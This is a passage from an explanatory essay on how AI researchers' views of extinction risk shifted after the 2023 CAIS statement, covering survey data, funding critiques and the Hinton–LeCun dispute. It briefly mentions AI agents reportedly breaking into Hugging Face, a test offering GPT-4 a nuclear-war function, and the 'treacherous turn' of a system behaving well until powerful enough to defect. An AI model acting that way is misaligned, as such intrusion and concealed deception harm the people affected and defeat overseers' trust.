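In a short preamble, CAIS says the statement aims to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures already share that concern. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Hendrycks told Roose that even people who worked in AI often wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", although many people expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

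Someone deciding whether to speak may care whether a view is common knowledge, as well as whether others hold it. Suppose a researcher learns over several lunches that most people in her department worry about extinction. Each told her alone, so each may believe the rest of the department finds the idea ridiculous. If she raises it at a meeting, the others may keep quiet or even laugh along because they don't know they are in the majority. A public list of signatories solves this problem, since anyone who reads it can assume that colleagues have read it too.

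A simple model shows how this can start a chain. Ten researchers all think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause extinction. They differ only in how many other signatures they need to see before they will sign a statement. The first needs one, the second needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. Left to themselves, none of them signs, because each is waiting for somebody else.

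Now suppose a laureate from outside the group signs. The first researcher sees one signature and adds hers. The second sees two and adds his, and so on until the tenth sees ten and signs too. All ten have now signed, though each still thinks the chance is 10 percent.

A small difference in one person's caution can break this chain. Suppose the fourth researcher waits for five signatures instead of four. After the third researcher signs, the list has four names. The fourth and fifth researchers both need five, so nobody else signs, and the list gains three new signatures instead of ten. But if the laureate is so well respected that his name counts for as much as three ordinary ones, the first three researchers sign at once. The list is then worth six signatures to those still waiting, and everyone signs after all.

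| Case | Researchers who sign | Private estimate of each |
|---|---|---|
| No laureate signs | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| A laureate signs and counts as one name | 10 of 10 | 10% |
| The same, but the fourth researcher waits for five names | 3 of 10 | 10% |
| The fourth waits for five, and the laureate counts as three names | 10 of 10 | 10% |

Someone who saw only the signatures would think opinion had changed greatly from case to case. The model is a version of the messenger explanation, but it explains public endorsement while private beliefs stay the same. If it describes what happened in 2023, Hinton and Bengio strongly influenced what researchers were willing to say, even if they changed few minds.

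CAIS made it easier for the first people to sign by collecting names before publishing any, so nobody had to be the only public signatory, even for a day. Before deciding whether to sign, recipients could also see from the three famous names in the email's subject line that they would be in good company.

Some evidence suggests that the statement brought out concern that researchers already held privately. Over half of the researchers whom Gates interviewed in early 2022 had at some point accepted the main argument in a private conversation. The list of signatories is weaker evidence. On 31 May it included seven AI Scientists from Toronto, Hinton's own university, more than from any other; Berkeley and MIT had five each. One would expect this if people take courage from nearby colleagues. But Toronto is also a large centre for AI research, and one of the seven, Roger Grosse, was discussing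 the danger with Hinton in February.

Signatures can also change what people believe. A researcher who respects Hinton may think extinction more likely once she sees that he takes it seriously, and become more willing to say so. The list of signatories can't separate these two effects. Separating them would require surveying the same researchers anonymously before and after the release. If only public endorsement changed, their anonymous answers would stay about the same while the number willing to give their names rose.

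The commenter who complained about missing signatures also questioned how useful the list was to most academics. He wrote that Hinton's name was impressive, but that most academics would not find collaborators in Hinton, Russell or Hassabis. They would have found it more useful to know who at their own institution had signed. By this reasoning, CAIS lost some of the list's benefit by being slow to add new names.

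The effect outside universities is easier to see. Another signatory wrote under the announcement that the statement had made extinction risk acceptable to discuss in polite conversation, as ChatGPT had done for the idea that AI could be very capable. The signatory's talks to charities, business leaders and officials almost always included a slide with the statement and some of the signatories' names. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #14*, his newsletter for that week, that when a reporter at the White House asked about extinction, this time "no one laughed".

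Other campaigners have since borrowed the format. In October 2025, the organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* also wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people opposed a rush to build superintelligence. They called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it, whereas Hendrycks had avoided attaching a demand.

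### Whether company heads had something to gain

Many critics suspected that the company heads who signed were advertising their products or seeking rules that would hurt their competitors. Warning that a product could end humanity also implies that it is very powerful. Amir Hajian, who ran data science at the Toronto company Arteria AI, told Brownell that the statement looked like "a way for Big Tech to build a moat around itself". Strict safety rules are expensive to follow, so in his view they "eliminate" everyone without a lot of money. Altman had given this suspicion some support by favouring a requirement that developers of the largest models register for a government licence.

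The suspicion applies more to Altman than to the list as a whole. The 103 professors outnumber the company employees, and most had no business that licensing would protect. The signatories also didn't ask for any particular rule, so none of them could use the statement alone to keep out a competitor. It could still help a company already lobbying for licences, because ministers who have heard the word "extinction" may be more willing to regulate.

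The company heads did not invent the idea that AI is dangerous. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts and signed the statement, says in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she has been close to the subject since at least 2009. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. The idea could still be useful to OpenAI, and Altman may have believed every word of the statement and also welcomed the publicity. But we can learn little from his motives about whether the argument is right. The complaint about the company heads resembles the one researchers had made about Bostrom and Musk, since both concern who is speaking.

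### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination against job applicants and the spread of false information. Hendrycks had tried to head off this criticism in the press release by also discussing malicious use and misinformation, and CAIS added that it was "crucial" to address harms people were already suffering. Brena nevertheless cited distraction among his reasons for not signing. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

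In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the statement, examines the charge that such warnings distract from AI's present harms. He points out that the charge assumes the two subjects compete for a fixed amount of attention. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on future catastrophe. If the total stays at 100 and catastrophe takes 50, present harms lose 30 hours. But the warning may also make politicians more interested in AI as a whole. If they then spend 200 hours on it, divided equally, present harms gain 20 hours, even though their share falls from 80 percent to half.

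Häggström treats the choice between these cases as an empirical question and cites two early studies. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that deals with present harms, and found signs of a substantial increase in the months after the two open letters of spring 2023. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first learned about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics. Neither study settles the matter. Millions of people also began using chatbots in the months after the letters, which would have drawn attention to present harms anyway. But the studies give critics less reason to be confident that one subject takes attention and resources from the other.

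Even if the critics were right about attention, some loss of attention elsewhere might be worth accepting if the danger of extinction is real, while any loss is a waste if the danger is imaginary. Häggström notes that critics from AI ethics seldom argue in any detail that it is imaginary, though he admits that his heart is mostly on the safety side.

### Who paid for the campaign

Brownell investigated the money behind the open letters, which she described as part of "a coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens human existence. The Future of Life Institute and CAIS shared a significant donor, Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much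 good as possible and had come to treat AI as a leading concern. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that such funding was probably influencing which problems junior academics chose to study.

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, replied that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. He said it had approached people about the CAIS statement because the two organisations shared a goal. Bengio said he belonged to neither organisation and did not consider himself an effective altruist. CAIS did not reply to Brownell on the record.

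Brownell was right about the coordination, which the organisers barely hid. Sutton complained of "a concerted effort" to change the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. CAIS had written on the day of release that it hoped to bring the risk further into that window. Moskovitz is 67th on the list of signatories, and three Open Philanthropy employees were on it by 31 May.

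Money from one foundation can explain why CAIS had the staff to collect hundreds of signatures in a few weeks. It explains much less about why Hinton signed, since AI progress had already alarmed him by February. Cho's point is harder to answer, because a grant can steer a young researcher towards a subject before she has formed a view of it, and her later signature would then partly reflect the grant.

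The organisers first asked people who were likely to agree, then those people's colleagues, and apparently did not ask Sutton. CAIS gives no figure for how many people declined, either in the press release or beside the names. The list of 161 AI scientists therefore does not show what share of the field would sign if asked, which could be one in ten or nine in ten.

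## What surveys of researchers show, 2016 to 2026

Anonymous surveys get closer than lists of signatures to what researchers privately believe, because respondents need not worry what colleagues will think and surveyors have good reason to approach sceptics. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the most useful for following opinion over time, because Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have asked researchers almost the same questions four times. The second wave ended in August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT came out. The third began in October 2023, a little over four months after the CAIS statement. The fourth followed in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

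### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can find an address for who published at certain leading venues the year before, regardless of reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, as Grace explains in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method. AI Impacts also pays respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

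In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use survey answers to work out a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half give their probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%.

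Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should happen at about the same time as every task, but the forecasts were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. No single date deserves much trust, but the dates are still useful for comparing survey waves because AI Impacts combines the two forms of the question in the same way each time.

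The survey asks all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, each respondent has also received one version of a more direct question about extinction. The general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A second version asks how likely this is if people are unable to control advanced AI, and a third, added in 2023, asks about the next 100 years.

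The table uses the general version of the direct question, except for the last 2024 figure, which combines all three versions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the other 2024 figures. Only 149 people received the general version in 2022, and the table shows only their median.

| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
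|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | Above 15% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Extinction or disempowerment: median | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: mean | Not asked | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | Not asked | – | 47% | 51% |

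The date from the 2022 survey sometimes appears as 2059 because small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it by a year, according to the preprint of the 2023 results by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

In 2016, AI Impacts asked only about the five outcomes, so the 10% from 2024 shouldn't be compared with a figure from that year. On the five-outcome question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes and found a median of 2%.

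The average answer to the same question fell after the CAIS statement. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and that the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of this drop may reflect a change in who finished the survey. More than a quarter of respondents left before the end in 2022, compared with 5% in 2023, and those who stayed in 2022 may have been more worried than those who left. Still, these figures show little sign that the field had just become alarmed.

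### How a median can double

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Suppose eleven researchers answer the question about extinction or disempowerment, and a year later one of them raises their estimate from 5% to 10%.

| | Eleven answers, in percent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25, 40, 75 | 5 | 16.1 |
| Second year | 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 25, 40, 75 | 10 | 16.5 |

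One person has raised her estimate by five points, which has doubled the median but raised the mean by less than half a point. The mean was already much higher than the median because the three most worried people account for almost four fifths of it.

The median can easily jump in a real survey, because people asked for a probability tend to give round numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, quotes a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25% in December 2024. When many people say 5%, many say 10% and few say anything in between, the median stays at 5% until more than half of the sample says 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%.

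In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general version of the question gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the version about losing control, 51% did, and the median was 10%. Weighted by the number of people who received each of the three versions, the 2023 share was about 47%, against 51% in 2024. A change of opinion among four or five researchers in every hundred would therefore have been enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%. The mean for the general version rose by two points. It would be misleading to report that researchers now consider extinction twice as likely as they did in 2023.

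The rise of four or five points is small but probably not due to chance in sampling. Its standard error would be about 1.6 points if both waves were random samples, but neither was, since most of the people invited did not answer.

### The people who did not answer

The response rate to the AI Impacts survey fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which could by itself have raised the median. Of every 1,000 researchers invited in 2023, about 150 answered, of whom roughly 70 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance and 80 gave it less. Of every 1,000 invited in 2024, about 100 answered, 51 giving at least 10% and 49 giving less. The number giving at least 10% therefore fell by 27%, and the number giving less fell by 39%. If less worried researchers had become somewhat more likely to ignore the email, the median would have doubled without anyone changing their mind. There is no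 evidence that this happened, but the two surveys don't rule it out.

Non-response also makes the 2023 figure of 5% a less reliable estimate for the field. We know only that about 7% of the people AI Impacts contacted gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Applying the 5% to the whole field requires assuming that the 85% who did not reply hold roughly the same views as those who did.

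Grace gives several reasons for thinking that the respondents were representative. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the risk was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have answered a 15-minute questionnaire to promote a cause.

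Grace also compared groups with response rates above and below average. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, so a complete sample might have given slightly less extreme results. People who took their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. If they had answered as often as everyone else, the survey would have shown slightly more worry.

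Self-selection can produce far more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a question adapted from ESPAI before the event began. Their median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the median for researchers in 2023. The comparison is rough because the wording was slightly different and not everyone in the audience was a researcher. But it shows how people answer when mainly those interested in the subject turn up, and ESPAI's respondents gave much lower answers.

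According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented in ESPAI's 2024 sample, because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. These researchers may well have different views from those surveyed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The interviewers picked a small number of prominent people, and one interviewer, David Krueger, has campaigned on the subject for years. The interviews can't correct ESPAI's figures, but they suggest that not all the researchers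 missing from its sample are relaxed about AI risk.

The increase from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023 seems to have mattered less. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. AI Impacts has not changed the list of venues since, so a change in venues did not cause the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024.

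Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Center for AI Safety, paid for part of the 2023 survey. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so she had little reason to please a funder, and that she spent much of it on payments meant to get uninterested researchers to take part. AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can check the calculations.

### What the wording does to the answers

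Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, objected to the questions. He thought many of them took the point of view of people already worried about existential risk, and that telling respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist could influence their answers.

This is a fair criticism of the question about the five outcomes, which opens with that assumption. It applies less to the question about extinction or disempowerment, which mentions only "future AI advances", so somebody who expects little from AI can answer 0%. Even then, naming a catastrophe may make it seem more likely. The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers everything from the death of everyone to a world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important, so there is no way to tell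 how much of the 5% or 10% is a forecast of death.

Small probabilities are also very sensitive to how a survey asks for them. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and her co-authors cite, ordinary college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question. Their estimates were far lower after they saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. But a researcher who writes 5% may mean only "unlikely, though I can't exclude it", and might have written 0.1% if the question had included a list of rare accidents.

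Researchers' answers also contradict one another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that HLMI can by definition do everything better than people, yet the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better at every profession two years after HLMI. He called this absurd, and he has a point. The gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation is just as odd. Many respondents were evidently giving quick impressions of questions they had hardly considered.

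All these problems affect the level of the figures more than their change over time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. If the wording inflates the answers, it should inflate them by about as much in each wave. That can explain why the median is 5% and not 0.5%, but not why it stayed at 5% for a while and then rose.

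### Dates moved first

ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement all came between the second and third waves. The clearest change over that period was in forecasts. The forecast date for HLMI had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to do 21 of 32 narrower tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents had, though the average shift across all 32 was only one year. This fits the first half of the capability explanation, that AI systems improved faster than researchers had expected. Hinton and Bengio may have contributed to the shift, since they had by then publicly shortened their own forecasts.

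The second half of the explanation is that shorter forecasts make researchers take the warning more seriously. The October 2023 figures for extinction showed little sign of this. The median was still 5%, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome had fallen. A defender of the capability explanation can reply that the general question includes no date. Someone who thinks HLMI would bring a 5% chance of extinction whenever it arrived has no reason to change her answer when she moves its arrival from 2060 to 2047, though she should feel more urgency, as Hinton and Bengio did.

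One ESPAI question comes close to measuring urgency. It presents Stuart Russell's account of why advanced AI could be dangerous, which is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then rate how important the problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 54% called it either very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. But most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, so they did not see it as urgent either, although they had just brought their forecasts forward by more than a decade.

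The figures also give little support to the messenger explanation as an account of researchers' private beliefs. If researchers had been waiting for respected colleagues to vouch for the danger, their estimates should have risen in the months after Hinton and Bengio did so. Respondents were also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in 2023, 55% did. The question does not specify which people, and respondents may have had the general public in mind. Even so, a larger drop might have been expected after two of the field's most famous members had voiced such concerns. Senior and junior researchers' 2023 estimates also differed little, although juniors should be more ready to defer to a famous name.

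The 2022 wave supports a narrower version of the messenger explanation. Before ChatGPT and before either laureate had spoken plainly, a majority of respondents already gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or disempowerment, but few of them mentioned their estimates in public. Hinton, Bengio and the CAIS statement could still change whether researchers spoke publicly about the risk, though ESPAI has no question about that.

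The median estimate of extinction risk reached 10% in December 2024, another fourteen months later. Over those months, the laureates kept warning, AI systems kept improving, and the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier. Either the warnings or the improvements could explain the rise if their effect took more than a year to appear. Improving capabilities are a slightly better explanation because HLMI forecasts moved before extinction estimates did, the order we would expect if capabilities drove the rise.

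### What changed before ChatGPT

Some opinions had shifted much earlier. AI Impacts asked whether society should give more priority to AI safety research, meaning research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted more. The share rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT and the laureates' warnings. Respondents were comparing with the amount of such work at the time, which was growing, so "more" in 2024 meant a larger total than in 2016.

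Answers about Russell's argument changed in a similar way. Respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had, and the 2023 answers showed the same pattern as those from 2022.

Neither explanation accounts for this. The laureates had not yet spoken, and researchers had not yet shortened their forecasts. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and for 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates. A more likely cause is that researchers became familiar with the subject in those years, through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the papers that followed it. But AI safety research covers more than extinction, and a researcher worried about biased hiring software could want more of it. In 2023 AI Impacts tested part of this by adding an example about bias for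 half of the respondents, which made no difference to their answers.

Researchers changed their minds less about the arguments specific to Bostrom. AI Impacts described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research, including research on AI, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly right. In 2023 AI Impacts also listed eleven traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043. The median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. Instrumental convergence predicts this trait, so most researchers seem to have doubted that step of the warning.

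Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose something slower than the current speed while 39% chose something faster. In 2024, the two groups were equal, at 34% each. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

### Other surveys, other questions

The largest survey of AI researchers so far seems at first to contradict ESPAI. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London heard from more than 4,000 of them. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked in an open question what worried them most.

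Both results can be right. The University College London survey's open question makes each person pick one worry, so it measures how prominent existential risk is in researchers' minds, while ESPAI measures how likely they say it is when asked about it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in 40 years may still be more troubled by fake videos that exist already. ESPAI's own respondents ranked their worries in much the same order. In 2024, 83% of them thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while under half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of the completed answers. These are reasonable complaints, but for the true share naming existential risk to reach even 10%, those researchers would have had to be much less likely than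 others to reply, and it is hard to see why they would be.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic. Karger's study asked specialists for the probability that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The question covers only extinction and has a deadline, both of which should lower the estimates compared with ESPAI's.

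Risk estimates are higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but that is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, and $100 billion is roughly the damage from a single very bad hurricane. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the risks that stayed above 10% even with sensible precautions. The results show a lot about how worried these experts are in general, but almost nothing about extinction.

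Surveys have asked researchers far more about their beliefs on AI risk than about their familiarity with the arguments. The main evidence on familiarity is still Severin Field's survey, in which 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Similarly, ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people seek them out. Both surveys indicate that a researcher can give a probability for extinction without knowing the main argument for it, since ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

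The most recent survey is also the weakest. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

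The Cybernews result is weak evidence of a sharp rise from the 34% who wanted slower progress in 2024. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is nine or ten points either way for a figure near 40%, and Cybernews asked different people a different question, with stopping among the possible answers. Almost half of its respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. The 9.7% is a share of people, whereas the 9% for extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 wave of ESPAI is an average probability, so their similarity is a coincidence.

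## 2023 to 2025: the dispute over what the laureates' authority is worth

LeCun held the same prize as Hinton and Bengio and attacked their warning as publicly as they gave it, so if prestige had changed researchers' minds about AI risk, he should have changed some of them back. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him in mid-June 2023 as calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In the ESPAI survey that October, researchers' median estimate of the risk had not changed. The warnings and dismissals may have cancelled out, or researchers may have ignored both.

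### The quarrel among friends

The split was recent. In 2022, according to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun were still both defending deep learning against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who said it had "hit a wall". The split was polite at first. In June 2023 Ng published a conversation with Hinton and said they both believed that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have, and that AI models understand the world.

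In October Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to get strict rules that would shut out competitors. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's explanation. Ng wrote in his newsletter that he feared lobbyists would use exaggerated risks such as extinction to win laws against open-source AI models, which anyone can download and alter.

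LeCun did not go as far as Ng, and thought some company leaders were sincerely worried but wrong. He attributed their error to an "unwarranted superiority complex" that led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. He also thought they wrongly assumed that superhuman AI was near and would behave like current language models. He noted that his employer, Meta, released its models openly. Hinton responded to the case for openness by sarcastically proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too.

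In the same weeks, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. LeCun posted a photograph of the three laureates together as a reminder that good friends can disagree about important things.

In late 2023 Ng also gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. He reported that he could not get it to use the function under any wording, and that it suggested things like a publicity campaign on climate change instead. The test is very close to Bengio's example of an AI that kills people to fix the climate, and GPT-4's answers plainly took into account that its user would not want that. The result is reassuring about careless instructions to a system of that kind, but much less so about Bostrom's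 treacherous turn, since a system that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise would also pass Ng's test.

The disagreement carried over into politics. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, while Ng and LeCun opposed it. The governor vetoed it.

### How much weight to give an equal

Hinton complained on X that by calling the risk minuscule, LeCun was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of many equally qualified experts. Hinton seems to be asking for fairness, but his complaint doesn't settle what probability a fair person should assign to the risk.

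Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and a third puts it at 0.01 percent. The ordinary average is 6.7 percent. Another standard method averages the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the cube root:

(1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9,999)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0107, which is a probability of about 1.1 percent

Both methods treat the three experts equally, but one gives a result six times higher than the other. The ordinary average barely changes if the sceptic says 0.0001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, while the second method is sensitive to extreme confidence. LeCun could therefore accept Hinton's principle and still arrive at a much lower estimate.

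Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Hinton's independent assessment puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50 percent. In public he usually says 10 to 20 percent, to allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried. If those colleagues average about 1 percent, a public figure of 15 percent means that he gives his own opinion a weight of roughly 0.3. People who treat the lower figure as Hinton's personal belief and then average it with LeCun's count the sceptics twice.

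### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, took up the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each side had one winner of the 2018 Turing Award, so the prize gave neither an advantage.

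Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarised the arguments while admitting that he was heavily biased towards Bengio's side. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but thought important elements were still missing. He thought that people would build it to be docile, that intelligence is not linked to a wish to dominate, and that well-meaning people would have better AI than criminals. He put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell thought that AI would stay below human level for a long time, that it had no will of its own, and that a superintelligent machine would understand what people really wanted. She also said that the subject distracted from present harms.

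LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion from partly conflicting premises, since LeCun allowed for a superintelligence that Mitchell ruled out for the foreseeable future. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, and von Wendt suspected that their agreement hurt them, because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience favoured the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first announced 61 percent in favour and later corrected this to 64. Munk Debates records the result as a swing of 3 points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

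The win was very small. If the two votes were separate random samples, each would need about 1,900 voters for a fall from 67 to 64 percent to be statistically significant. Nobody has published how many people answered the email, or whether the winning side's supporters were more likely to reply. Almost everyone in the audience had said they could be persuaded, and after hearing two laureates contradict each other, they voted much as before. This is consistent with the idea that equal authorities cancel each other out, but the arguments could equally have done so, and presumably few of the voters were AI researchers.

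In his first summary, von Wendt, a sympathetic listener, wrote that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to correct this. The figure was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Bengio had been reporting their views, not his own estimate.

### LeCun and Sutton since the debate

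LeCun has kept to his position and made it more precise. He proposes an alternative he calls objective-driven AI, a design that can act only to fulfil objectives people give it, within guardrails built into its structure. When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, and named empathy and obedience to people as two of the drives he would build in. By then the two men agreed that a powerful system needs built-in motives that favour people. LeCun treats this as ordinary engineering that will improve with each version, while Hinton doubts that anyone knows how to do it yet.

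LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level AI, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds systems that learn how the physical world behaves. During the debate he had predicted that language models would soon be obsolete, which one of von Wendt's readers called "audacious". More than three years later, systems developed from those models still lead the field, although developers now train them in many ways besides predicting text.

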